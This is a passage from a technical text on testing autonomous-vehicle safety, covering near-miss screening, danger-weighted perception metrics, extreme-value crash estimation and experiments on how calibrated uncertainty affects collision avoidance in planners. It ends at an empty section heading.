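The tester begins by searching the logs with loose thresholds on several measures, and adds every hard brake, sharp swerve and driver takeover. Fixed thresholds usually cover two road users at a time, so they can miss danger that comes from several at once. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to give each recorded scene a risk score. Its AUROC on the FLUID dataset was 0.792, which is good enough to decide which scenes people should look at first, but not to count near misses.

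The tester should also check a random sample of the encounters that the search did not select. If a sample of 300 contains no near misses, the 3/*n* bound still allows a near-miss rate of up to 1 per cent. In a log with 100,000 unselected encounters, the search could therefore have overlooked up to 1,000 near misses.

The tester then compares each candidate with an independent record of where the road users were. At a junction, a roadside lidar can provide this record. Salah and colleagues report that such a lidar typically covers a radius of up to 100 metres. Its range falls in heavy rain, fog and snow, when the car's own sensors are also likely to perform worst. Salah and colleagues also warn that a roadside system with good detection scores can still produce unstable tracks if it swaps two road users' identities or its clock drifts.

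The tester then reconstructs the encounter by estimating each road user's position, speed and size at each moment, with an error range for each estimate. If the gap was 12 ± 1 metres and the closing speed was 10 ± 1 m/s, the time to collision was between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. The required deceleration was between 3.1 and 5.5 m/s², so it may or may not have exceeded a threshold of 4 m/s².

Finally, the tester replays the encounter in simulation. The first run uses the original perception output, and the simulated car should brake when the real one did. If it doesn't, the reconstruction or the simulator needs correcting before the tester changes anything else. Later runs change one thing at a time. The tester can replace the output with the true positions, delay the first detection, move a bounding box or remove it. For the car closing at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking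 at 8 m/s², the results would be:

| Delay in detection | Gap at detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 m | stops 2.75 m short |
| 0.25 s | 9.5 m | stops 0.25 m short |
| 0.5 s | 7 m | hits the obstacle at 6 m/s |
| no detection | – | hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |

This car could tolerate a delay of just under 0.28 seconds. A margin like this is often more useful than the original TTC because it accounts for the car's reaction time and braking.

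Replays become less reliable as the simulated car moves away from its recorded path, because the recorded road users don't react to it. A vehicle behind may drive into it, for example. The tester can use a model of human behaviour to control the other road users, but the result then depends on that model too.

### When the tested system measures its own danger

Many driving logs contain time-to-collision (TTC) values calculated from the system's own detections. If the system never detects a pedestrian, the log has no distance or speed for her and records no near miss, however close the car came.

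A log that includes only the near misses in which the system detected the other road user can make a worse system look better. Suppose version A has 50 near misses and detects the other road user in all of them, so its log contains 50. Version B has 80 near misses but never detects the other road user in 40 of them, so its log contains only 40. B appears to have 20 per cent fewer near misses than A, but it actually has 60 per cent more.

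Smaller perception errors also distort the count. If the system places a cyclist 2 metres too far away, it overstates the time to collision (TTC), and a false detection can create a near miss with an object that doesn't exist. A near miss detected late may still be logged, but the danger will appear shorter than it was.

An independent reference removes the circularity, as long as the tester applies it to whole drives and not just to the candidates found in the log. If that is too expensive, driver takeovers and hard braking by a human can reveal some undetected road users. But these signals appear only if someone reacted, so the log may contain no trace of a pedestrian whom both the system and a distracted driver missed.

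With two sources, the tester can estimate how many near misses both have overlooked. Suppose the car's log contains 40 near misses, a roadside lidar finds 50, and 30 appear in both. If the two sources miss encounters independently, the total is about

40 × 50 / 30 = 67.

Together they found 60, so about seven are missing. The true number is probably higher, because fog or a parked van can hide the same pedestrian from both.

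### Weighting perception errors by danger

Near misses are rare, but perception errors are common, so testers can also score every error by how much danger it could have caused. The simplest such score is a weighted recall. Suppose there are ten pedestrians, one in the car's path with a weight of 1 and nine on the pavement with a weight of 0.05 each. A detector that misses only the one in the path has a recall of 90 per cent but a weighted recall of 0.45 / 1.45, or 31 per cent.

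Kaul and colleagues use braking as the weight. A missed object scores the highest deceleration that the car would have needed at any time while the object was undetected. A false detection scores the average deceleration it would have called for, multiplied by its duration. One false object that called for 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that called for 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5. These are the totals for cars in nuScenes:

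| | Missed cars | Total braking score (m/s²) | False cars | Total speed loss (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than AB3DMOT, but its false detections would have caused less braking. BEVFusion did by far the best on false detections and the worst on missed cars. These results don't show which detector is safest. All three used a confidence cut-off of 0.1, but their confidences are calibrated differently, so that cut-off gives each a different balance between missed and false detections.

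The absolute values also need caution. One false object had a speed loss of 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is possible only because the recorded car never slowed down. The totals for missed cars use the broad path check, so they include many cars far to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose cases to examine, not to certify safety.

### EPSM and simulated accidents

EPSM combines danger and expected injury in a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. It builds on a metric from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020). That metric is based on the quality of a detection, the relevance of the object and the time taken to detect it.

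EPSM gives each road user a criticality. One of its formulas for vehicles is

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5))),

which gives almost 1 at a TTC of 1 second and almost 0 at 4 seconds. Other formulas cover vehicles that would pass close by without contact and vehicles behind the car, and the highest result counts. For the car closing at 10 m/s, criticality is 0.98 at a TTC of 1.2 seconds and 0.995 at 0.7 seconds. The half-second delay that caused a collision in the replay barely changes it.

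For pedestrians, criticality is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they cover in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres at walking pace. The radius doesn't depend on the car's speed, although a car at 10 m/s covers 6 metres in 0.6 seconds.

The second part, severity, comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 36 km/h, the model gives a 46 per cent chance of death or serious injury. EPSM turns this into a severity of 0.37 out of 1, because it treats any chance below 50 per cent as a prediction of no harm to the pedestrian. That choice seems hard to defend in a safety score.

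Criticality multiplied by severity gives the weight of an error. The worst error counts 16 times and the second worst four times. Suppose three road users are equally critical, and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.9. The object score is then

1 − (16 × 0.9) / (16 + 4 + 1) = 0.31,

although the detector found two of the three. EPSM then combines the object score with a score for lane detection in a way that gives more influence to the worse of the two.

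Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents (4,995 frames) from the DeepAccident dataset. Object detection had a mean F1 score of 0.974, while the mean EPSM score was 0.552. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the F1 score covers only objects and the EPSM score also includes lanes. The object safety score alone averaged 0.697. Lane detection had an F1 score of 0.869 and a safety score of 0.542, so it accounted for much of the low EPSM score.

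One scene shows the value of danger weighting more clearly than the averages do. The car approached a junction without detecting another car coming from the left, and the two later collided. Over 28 frames, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other road users.

The detections came from a statistical sensor model in which the chance of detection depends on distance, whereas a real detector may repeatedly miss a particular kind of object. All the scenes ended in a collision, so the averages don't apply to ordinary driving. The detections didn't control a car, so the study can't show whether a car with low-scoring detections would crash where one with high-scoring detections would not.

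### Where near misses come from

Besides their own logs, testers can use naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit instruments to volunteers' cars and record ordinary trips. These capture near misses that nobody would report, but the drivers may not be typical. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that young and old drivers are over-represented in SHRP2, a large American study of this kind. Most of these recordings show human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from a driving system's.

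*SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 2,119 first-person videos of cars with driver-assistance systems, collected from social media sites including YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. A program searched more than 300,000 videos for phrases such as "self-driving vehicle near miss", and people then selected and labelled the useful ones. The dataset contains 1,040 videos of collisions, 602 of near misses and 477 of system errors that a driver corrected.

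Near misses are far more common than collisions on the road, but SAVeD contains 1.7 collisions for every near miss because of selection bias. People are more likely to save and upload a crash, and a driver who doesn't notice a near miss has no reason to upload anything. Zhai and colleagues make clear that the number of videos for each kind of error doesn't show how often it happens. Similarly, 87 per cent of the cases are on dry roads, but nobody can calculate whether dry or wet roads are more dangerous without knowing how far these cars drove on each.

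The videos are still useful as examples of what can go wrong. In the collisions, the cars began to avoid the other road user an average of 1.07 seconds before impact. A video usually can't show whether the system detected the danger late or detected it early and decided late, because it contains no perception output.

Measuring danger from a single camera is also difficult. Zhai and colleagues estimate an object's distance in successive frames and calculate time to collision (TTC) from the change. At 30 frames per second, a car closing at 10 m/s gets only 33 centimetres nearer between frames. If the car is 12 metres away and the estimated change is off by 10 centimetres, the calculated TTC is 0.9 or 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Averaging over more frames reduces this error but delays the response to sudden braking.

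### Do near misses track crashes?

Near misses can stand in for crashes only if places or systems with more near misses also have more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, tested this for hard braking on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. It compared the rate of hard braking by cars using Google's navigation with ten years of police-reported crashes, after accounting for road type, ramps and several other features.

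Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California, but the relation was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23 compared with 0.02 in California. If the study used natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking goes with about 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California. Hard braking can therefore help an authority choose which roads to inspect, but using one state's coefficient to estimate crashes in another would give badly wrong numbers.

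The study also covers roads, not driving systems. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all, so a low rate of hard braking could mean either safe driving or poor perception.

### The extreme-value method

Extreme-value theory goes further and estimates the number of crashes from near misses alone. It uses the way encounters become rarer as they become more dangerous and extends the pattern to the point of contact. The common version, called peaks over threshold, works as follows:

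1. The tester finds the lowest TTC in each encounter and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that larger values are more dangerous and contact is at 0.
2. The tester chooses a threshold *u*, such as −1.5 seconds, and keeps the encounters above it.
3. A program fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceed *u*. The curve has a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ*.
4. The probability that one of these encounters reaches contact is

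*R* = (1 + *ξ* × (0 − *u*) / *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

5. The expected number of crashes is *R* multiplied by the number of encounters above the threshold, scaled up to the period of interest.

Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the fit gives *σ* = 0.5 and *ξ* = −0.3. Then *R* is 0.1^3.33, or 0.00046, and the method predicts about 0.5 crashes.

The prediction is very sensitive to the curve's shape, *ξ*. With the same *σ*, a shape of −0.25 gives 3.9 crashes, while a shape of −0.35 gives none because the curve ends before it reaches contact. In a real fit, *σ* and *ξ* change together, which reduces this sensitivity. But the tester is still using only 1,000 cases to estimate the rate of an event that happens about once in 2,000.

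SAVeD gives a reason to be cautious about crash probabilities estimated from fitted curves. Zhai and colleagues fitted a related extreme-value curve to their near misses, and it gave a crash probability of zero on every type of road. They also fitted curves to the collision videos for each road type, and these gave probabilities of only 0.16 to 0.65 per cent, even though every video ended in contact.

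### Validation against real crashes

Early results were mixed. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* reviews a study by Songchitruksa and Tarko that got promising estimates from video of real traffic, and one by Zheng and colleagues on motorway lane changes that had a relatively high prediction error.

Liu and colleagues made a more recent comparison, with near misses from simulation. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five separate hours each, with a traffic model that had learned from recordings of human drivers. They then compared the predicted crashes per year with police records from 2021 to 2023. The table shows four of the junctions, with predictions from separate fits for each hour and from one fit to all five hours:

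| Recorded crashes per year | 95% interval | Prediction, separate fits | Prediction, one fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The average of the separate fits fell inside the interval at all five junctions, while the single fit did so at three. The same method with a simpler, rule-based traffic model gave only zero or invalid predictions.

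The predictions fell inside all five intervals, but this is weak evidence because the intervals are wide, as the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years. A constant guess of 1.2 crashes a year would also fall inside all five, with an average error of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the separate fits. Unlike the method, that guess uses advance knowledge of the typical crash rate, but it shows how easy the test was to pass. The predictions at two junctions also fell almost to zero when the researchers pooled the data, which is worrying because more data should make an estimate more stable.

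The scaling has two further problems. The simulation reproduced a weekday morning rush hour, but the formula applies its result to every hour of the year, including nights. The paper's printed formula also leaves out the number of encounters above the threshold, so anyone repeating the method should check whether the predictions include it.

Other validations are small too. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) compared two rear-end collisions with 492 short gaps between vehicles. The observed collision probability was 0.4 per cent, and the stated 95 per cent interval was −0.2 to 1.0 per cent. A probability can't be negative, and an exact calculation gives about 0.05 to 1.5 per cent. A prediction could be three times too high or too low and still fall within that range.

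### Objections and replies

Critics object that near misses and crashes may have different causes. In a near miss, someone usually braked or swerved in time, and a crash may happen because no one did. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* gives the usual reply for rear-end encounters, which is that the car in front may behave the same way in both, and the near miss becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard.

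That reply is reasonable when the failure is a matter of degree, but the Leeds study provides some evidence for the objection. Its traffic model produced realistic near misses but very unrealistic crashes. At one junction it had 27 crashes in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, while the real junction had fewer than three. Realistic near misses therefore did not guarantee that the model also reproduced whatever causes real crashes.

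Supporters also point out that waiting for enough crashes takes years, and by then the developer will have replaced the software. This is a good argument for using near misses to compare two versions on the same encounters, where errors in converting near misses to crashes matter less, but it doesn't make the predicted crash rate more accurate.

Perception failures are the hardest part of estimating an automated car's crash risk from near misses. Suppose a car brakes normally in 99,990 of 100,000 encounters with other road users, but never detects the road user in the other 10 and hits two of them. An extreme-value curve fitted to the encounters in the car's log can estimate how often the car brakes slightly too late. It can't predict the two crashes, because the undetected road users aren't in the log and the car's behaviour towards them is unrelated to how it brakes for those it detects.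 To estimate that risk, the tester has to count the undetected road users with an independent reference and replay those encounters separately.

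## Comparing collision avoidance with calibrated and uncalibrated uncertainty

Correcting a detector's uncertainty estimates prevents collisions only if it changes what the car does. Testers check this by running the same encounters in closed loop with corrected and uncorrected estimates. The result depends on how the planner uses the estimates. Some planners use them to decide whether to brake, and others to decide how much room to leave.

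### When to brake

A planner that weighs costs brakes when driving on has the higher expected cost. With *p* as the probability of a collision if the car drives on, *C* as the cost of a collision and *B* as the cost of braking needlessly, it brakes if

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If a collision is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold for braking is 1 per cent, assuming that braking always prevents the collision. If braking works only half the time, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent.

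Suppose needless braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 99, so the planner brakes when the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. If the true probability is 5 per cent but the planner receives 0.5 per cent, it drives on, and the average loss is 4.95 instead of the 0.95 from braking. If the true probability is 0.5 per cent but the planner receives 5 per cent, it brakes, and the average loss is 0.995 instead of the 0.495 from driving on. Overconfidence therefore adds 4 to the average loss, eight times as much as underconfidence adds. An error adds no loss if it leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold. For example, a planner that receives 20 per cent instead of 60 still brakes. A correction can therefore halve the average calibration error without changing any braking decisions.

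The cost of a collision also depends on speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made it proportional to the square of the speed. If the ratio is 99 to 1 at one speed, it is 396 to 1 at twice that speed, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.25 per cent. Their method let a drone and a model car learn about obstacles from gentle collisions. It raised the collision probability when the network was unsure:

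probability used = *L*(average score + *λ* × standard deviation of the score),

where *L* converts a score into a probability. An average score of −4 means a probability of 1.8 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2 and *λ* = 1, the robot uses 11.9 per cent instead and slows down. Kahn and colleagues report substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training. But the user chooses *λ* to set the level of caution, so the 11.9 per cent is a deliberately pessimistic figure, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the robot collides.

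### How much room to leave

A chance constraint converts uncertainty into distance. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, compare their own planner with one that uses a version from a 2019 paper on small drones by Zhu and Alonso-Mora. For a limit of 1 per cent, the distance between the two road users must be at least

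*D* + 2.33 × *σ*.

Here *D* is the distance at which they would touch and *σ* is the stated standard deviation along the line between them. A normally distributed error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in one direction 1 per cent of the time.

With a stated error of 0.3 metres, the planner leaves a margin of 0.70 metres. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 metres, that margin is only 1.16 standard deviations and the risk is 12 per cent, so the planner should leave 1.40 metres instead.

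| Stated error | True error | Margin | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.70 m | 1% |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.70 m | 12% |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 1.40 m | 1% |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 1.40 m | about 2 in a million |

A stricter risk limit is a poor remedy for overconfidence. If the developer lowers the limit from 1 to 0.1 per cent but leaves the stated error at 0.3 metres, the margin grows to 0.93 metres and the actual risk falls only to 6 per cent. The actual risk is then 61 times the new limit, compared with 12 times the old one.

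Because the limit applies to each time step separately, a 1 per cent limit over a plan of 40 steps allows a total risk of up to 40 per cent in the worst case. Positions at successive steps are closely related, so the total is usually much nearer to the risk at the most dangerous step. Testers therefore can't compare a collision rate per encounter directly with the limit per step.

### When too much uncertainty stops the car, or hides an obstacle

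Underconfidence can stop a car that has room to pass. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the road leaves 1 metre between her and the car's path. The car needs 0.70 metres of clearance with the correct error of 0.3 metres, so it drives past, but with a stated error of 0.6 metres it needs 1.40 metres and waits until she leaves. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

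*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares online conformal methods, which adjust error ranges as new errors arrive, using a simulated robot in a crowd. When the conditions changed, one method's ranges repeatedly grew to infinity, and its planner could often find no permitted path. With that method, the robot reached its goal in 20 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for the method the paper proposes, and took twice as long. Its collision rate was lower, at 10 per cent against 20, but the main experiments had only ten trials per setting. If this comparison also had ten, the difference is a single collision.

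Too much uncertainty can also have the opposite effect and make a dangerous path look safe. Suppose an object is directly ahead and the car will hit it if its true position is within 1 metre to either side of the car's centre line. The collision zone is then 2 metres wide. With a stated standard deviation *σ*, the calculated collision probability is the share of the normal distribution that falls inside the zone:

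| Stated error | Calculated collision probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 95% |
| 1 m | 68% |
| 5 m | 16% |
| 20 m | 4% |

In every row, the best estimate puts the object in the middle of the car's path. At a standard deviation of 20 metres, most of the probability lies outside the zone, and a planner with a 5 per cent limit would drive on. This problem is called probability dilution, and researchers have also described it in predicting satellite collisions. It occurs at a smaller standard deviation if the position is uncertain in two directions. For a zone 2 metres square, a standard deviation of 8 metres in each direction reduces the probability to 1 per cent.

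The margin rule doesn't have this problem. With a stated error of 20 metres, it would require a margin of 47 metres, so the car would stop. The same wrong error estimate can therefore make one planner stop the car and another drive it into the obstacle. A tester can check for dilution by placing an object in the car's path, increasing only the object's stated error, and seeing whether the car speeds up.

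### A fair experiment

To isolate the effect of calibration, the tester uses one planner, one detector and one set of scenarios, and changes only the uncertainty that the planner receives:

| Arm | Input to the planner |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | detected positions only |
| Uncalibrated | positions and the detector's own standard deviations |
| Calibrated | the same positions, with standard deviations corrected on other drives |
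| Fixed margin | positions, and one margin for every road user, equal to the calibrated arm's average |

The fourth arm, which uses a fixed margin, tests whether calibration reduces collisions only by widening the margins. Most uncalibrated detectors in the tests described earlier were overconfident, so calibrating them makes the car keep further away from people, and almost any planner will hit fewer people that way. If the fixed margin prevents as many collisions as calibrated uncertainty without slowing the car more, the developer could have added a constant instead of calibrating the detector.

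Whether calibrated uncertainty reduces collision risk at the same average distance depends on how much the position errors vary between pedestrians. Suppose the error has a true standard deviation of 0.2 metres for half the pedestrians and 1 metre for the other half. To limit the risk to 1 per cent for everyone, the calibrated planner leaves 0.47 metres for the first group and 2.33 metres for the second, an average of 1.40. A fixed margin of 1.40 metres is far more than the first group needs but leaves the second with a risk of 8 per cent, so the average risk is 4 per cent, four times as high. If the standard deviation were the same for every pedestrian, the two planners would behave identically.

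The tester should set the fixed margin from pilot runs, because the calibrated planner's average depends on where it drives. For each arm, the report should give:

- collisions per encounter, with impact speeds
- near misses, with the measure of danger and its threshold
- progress, as the share of runs completed and the time taken
- needless braking, such as braking harder than 3 m/s² when the same planner with the true positions would not have done so
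- predicted and observed collision risk

Progress matters because a car can avoid collisions by never moving. For the last item, the tester adds up the risks the planner predicted for the plans it carried out. If they sum to 20 over 2,000 encounters and the car has 60 collisions, the planner predicted only a third of the collisions that occurred. This can happen even when the detector is well calibrated, because a planner that picks the safest-looking of several hundred paths tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated.

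The tester needs about 2,300 independent encounters per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2 to 1 per cent. Using the same scenarios and random seeds in every arm can reduce this number, because some of the random variation cancels out.

### DUCCT-MPPI, a robot among pedestrians

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested a planner with deliberately wrong uncertainty estimates. They simulated a small wheeled robot, with a top speed of 1 m/s, travelling 36 metres along a corridor 6 metres wide while 6, 12 or 18 pedestrians walked along or across it. They ran each setting at least 100 times.

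Their planner, DUCCT-MPPI, repeats these steps 20 times a second:

1. It makes 400 random variations of its previous plan, each covering the next two seconds in 40 steps.
2. It calculates how uncertainty about the robot's own position will develop along the previous plan, and uses this result for all 400 variations.
3. At each time step, it samples 20,000 points in the area. For each point, it multiplies the probability that the robot will cover it by the probability that at least one pedestrian will be there. These products give the collision probability.
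4. It adds a cost for this risk, rejects plans above a limit, and averages the rest, giving cheaper plans more weight. The robot carries out the first command of the result.

The paper is unclear about the risk limit. One formula sets it at 5 per cent, but the printed rejection rule rejects only plans with a risk above 95 per cent. If the software follows the printed rule, almost all of the effect came from the added cost rather than the chance constraint.

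The first experiment compared three planners with default settings. Ordinary MPPI doesn't calculate collision probabilities, while DRA-MPPI does but treats the robot's own position as exact. Each cell shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, then the share of time it spent in contact with a pedestrian:

| | 6 pedestrians | 12 pedestrians | 18 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 91.2% / 2.5% | 62.7% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 6.0% |
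| DRA-MPPI | 86.4% / 1.1% | 75.0% / 3.2% | 50.4% / 4.7% |
| DUCCT-MPPI | 97.2% / 1.4% | 90.8% / 3.5% | 78.0% / 4.2% |

DUCCT-MPPI reached the goal most often at every density, but DRA-MPPI spent less time in contact at the two lower densities. "Contact" means that the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 metres apart, and a run with contact could still count as successful. The contact figures include only successful runs, so for ordinary MPPI with 18 pedestrians, they leave out more than half the runs, possibly the worst ones.

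### What happened when the uncertainty was wrong

In the second experiment, Serfling and colleagues made DUCCT-MPPI overconfident or underconfident about the pedestrians' future positions and, separately, about the robot's own position. These are the results with 18 pedestrians:

| Pedestrians' positions | Robot's position | Reached goal | Average time | In contact | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
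| overconfident | overconfident | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 4.82% | 0.09% |
| overconfident | underconfident | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 5.31% | 0.04% |
| underconfident | overconfident | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 4.06% | 1.59% |
| underconfident | underconfident | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 4.83% | 0.76% |
| default | default | 78.0% | 48.2 s | 4.20% | not given |

In the third row, caution made the robot about 20 per cent slower than in the first row, although it reached its goal more often than in any other row. With 12 pedestrians, the robot took 62.6 seconds at the same setting instead of 46.4.

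Serfling and colleagues attribute the fourth row to probability dilution. When they made the planner underconfident about the robot's position as well as the pedestrians, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and its success rate fell by 28 points, as expected from dilution. But making the planner underconfident about the robot's position also lowered the success rate by 40 points when it was overconfident about the pedestrians, so the drop doesn't require underconfidence about both.

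Less accurate localisation may also help explain why the robot failed more often. The researchers changed the robot's stated position error by changing the noise settings of its localisation software. Those settings can also affect how accurately the software locates the robot, particularly in a corridor without landmarks. A cleaner test would leave the localisation unchanged and scale only the uncertainty passed to the planner.

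The underconfidence about pedestrians was also extreme. The inflation factor multiplied the variance by 1.2 at each prediction step. If the software applied it at all 40 steps, the stated standard deviation grew about 38-fold in two seconds, on top of its normal growth.

The paper concludes that overconfidence leads to safety violations. It gives strong evidence that the risk estimates were poor. With both inputs overconfident, the robot was in contact about 50 times as often as predicted. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for contact, 0 for none), was 0.047. This is only slightly better than the score of about 0.048 that a planner would get by always predicting zero risk.

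The evidence that overconfidence made the robot drive worse is much weaker. With both 6 and 12 pedestrians, the fully overconfident planner reached its goal in 99.1 per cent of runs, while the default planner did so in 97.2 and 90.8 per cent respectively. With 18, the overconfident planner again reached its goal more often, but it spent slightly more time in contact.

Predicted risk was too low in every setting at every density, even where the uncertainty was underconfident. This may be partly because the planner and the contact count use different collision zones. The planner's zone, as printed, is a square with sides of 0.8 metres, while contact is counted within a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, which has about three times the area. Even perfectly calibrated position uncertainty would then give a predicted risk that was too low. Testers should therefore check that predicted and observed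 risk use the same definition of a collision before comparing them.

The experiment also has no arm with calibrated uncertainty. The default settings are untuned, and the paper gives no predicted risk for them. The experiment shows that wrong uncertainty can greatly change a robot's behaviour, sometimes in an unexpected direction, but it can't show how many collisions correct uncertainty would prevent. A robot moving at walking pace can also stop in a distance that a car at 48 km/h covers in a fraction of a second.

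### Two vehicles at a junction

Xu and colleagues simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a four-way junction. The test car had no advance information about whether the other vehicle would go straight, turn left or turn right. Their system estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, predicts a path with error ranges for each, and calculates the probability of a collision at the point where the vehicles would be closest. If this probability is above 1 per cent for the most likely manoeuvre, the system marks the area the other vehicle would sweep through and confines the test car to a rectangle covering the part of its lane before that area. The planner can always find a path inside this rectangle.

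| | Collisions | Reached the exit | Average time | Planning cycles without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 100% | 11.9 s | 0% |
| Chance constraint | 10% | 58% | 11.9 s | 14.2% |
| No uncertainty | 36% | 64% | 7.7 s | 0% |

The large differences have little to do with calibration. The planner without uncertainty also assumed that the other vehicle would keep going straight. Of its 36 collisions, 35 happened when that vehicle turned left. A planner that predicted the turn but ignored the error ranges might have avoided most of them.

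The chance-constrained planner used the same predictions as the full system. As the error ranges grew along the predicted path, the required clearance became wider than the lane, and the planner found no solution. It then repeated its last workable command, which Xu and colleagues give as the main cause of its collisions. It might have collided less often if it had braked instead, so part of the 10-point difference is due to this poor fallback.

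The study also removed parts of the full system one at a time. Collisions rose to 29 per cent when a randomly chosen manoeuvre replaced the estimate, and to 9 per cent with straight-line predictions. Both changes made the predictions less accurate and also changed their uncertainty.

In the third removal, Xu and colleagues gave the system almost perfect position measurements, but collisions rose from 0 to 5 per cent. According to the paper, the system underestimated its risk, drove more aggressively and left too little room to brake. Uncertainty about position had apparently provided a margin for other errors, and the better measurements removed that margin. But there were only five collisions, and if the two versions were equally safe, all five would still occur in this one about 3 per cent of the time.

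The study tests the effect of using uncertainty but not the effect of calibrating it. It doesn't compare predicted risks with observed ones, and no arm keeps the same predictions while changing the size of their error ranges. The simulated measurement errors were Gaussian, as the system's filters assume, so the uncertainty estimates may have been unusually accurate. By the 3/*n* rule, having no collisions in 100 encounters is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

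The system acts only on the most likely manoeuvre, a design choice that deserves a separate test. If the other vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of turning away and a 45 per cent chance of crossing the car's path, the total risk could be about 45 per cent, but the system considers only the harmless turn. Xu and colleagues say that the estimated position becomes more uncertain in such cases, which raises the calculated risk and makes the car more cautious. In a run with two small real robots, one robot's zigzagging, which fitted none of the three manoeuvres, did have this effect, and the robots didn't collide. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, so the run did not test perception.

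### Larger boxes with a guarantee

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) use conformal prediction to choose how much to enlarge every box a detector outputs. Their robot dog walks through rooms full of chairs.

Calibration has to account for the planner, because larger boxes send the robot along different paths, where it sees the chairs from different angles. An enlargement calibrated on the old paths may not be enough on the new ones. Dixit and colleagues therefore simulated 400 rooms and checked the detector from 2,000 positions where a planner might place the robot. For each room, they found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes contain all the visible chairs from every position. They then chose an enlargement large enough for the desired share of rooms.

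The guarantee covers at least 85 per cent of new rooms, with 99 per cent confidence that the 400 calibration rooms were not misleadingly easy. In those rooms, the enlarged boxes contain every visible chair from every position checked, so a planner that stays in the free space won't hit one. This assumes the chairs don't move, the robot knows its own position, and new rooms come from the same mix as the calibration rooms. A guarantee that allows failure in up to 15 per cent of rooms would be far too weak for a car.

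With the new method, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. With a simpler conformal method, which averaged the errors over positions, it collided in 14 per cent of rooms. In 30 real rooms, the robot avoided collisions in 90 per cent of rooms with the new method, but hit a chair in half of the rooms with the simpler one. The 90 per cent result is compatible with a true rate of about 73 to 98 per cent, so the real-world test alone does not confirm the promised rate of 85 per cent.

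The objection about wider margins applies fully here. The new method enlarged the boxes by 0.75 metres on each side in simulation and 0.73 in the real rooms, while the simpler one added 0.05 and 0.02. Any method that added 0.75 metres would probably have prevented many of the same collisions. The new method also uses a fixed margin, because it enlarges every box by the same amount, so the calibrated and fixed-margin arms of the experiment above would be identical. Calibration provides a way to choose the margin before the test and a stated reason to expect it to be large enough.

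The width has a price. Dixit and colleagues also tested three versions with a retrained detector, using different numbers of rooms for retraining and calibration:

| Enlargement | Collisions | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 m | 0% | 94% |
| 0.68 m | 0% | 89% |
| 0.93 m | 0% | 76% |

The extra 29 centimetres prevented no collisions in this test, and the robot reached its goal less often. On a street with 3 metres between parked cars, adding 0.75 metres on each side would leave 1.5 metres, which is too narrow for most cars.

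### Ranking danger and estimating it

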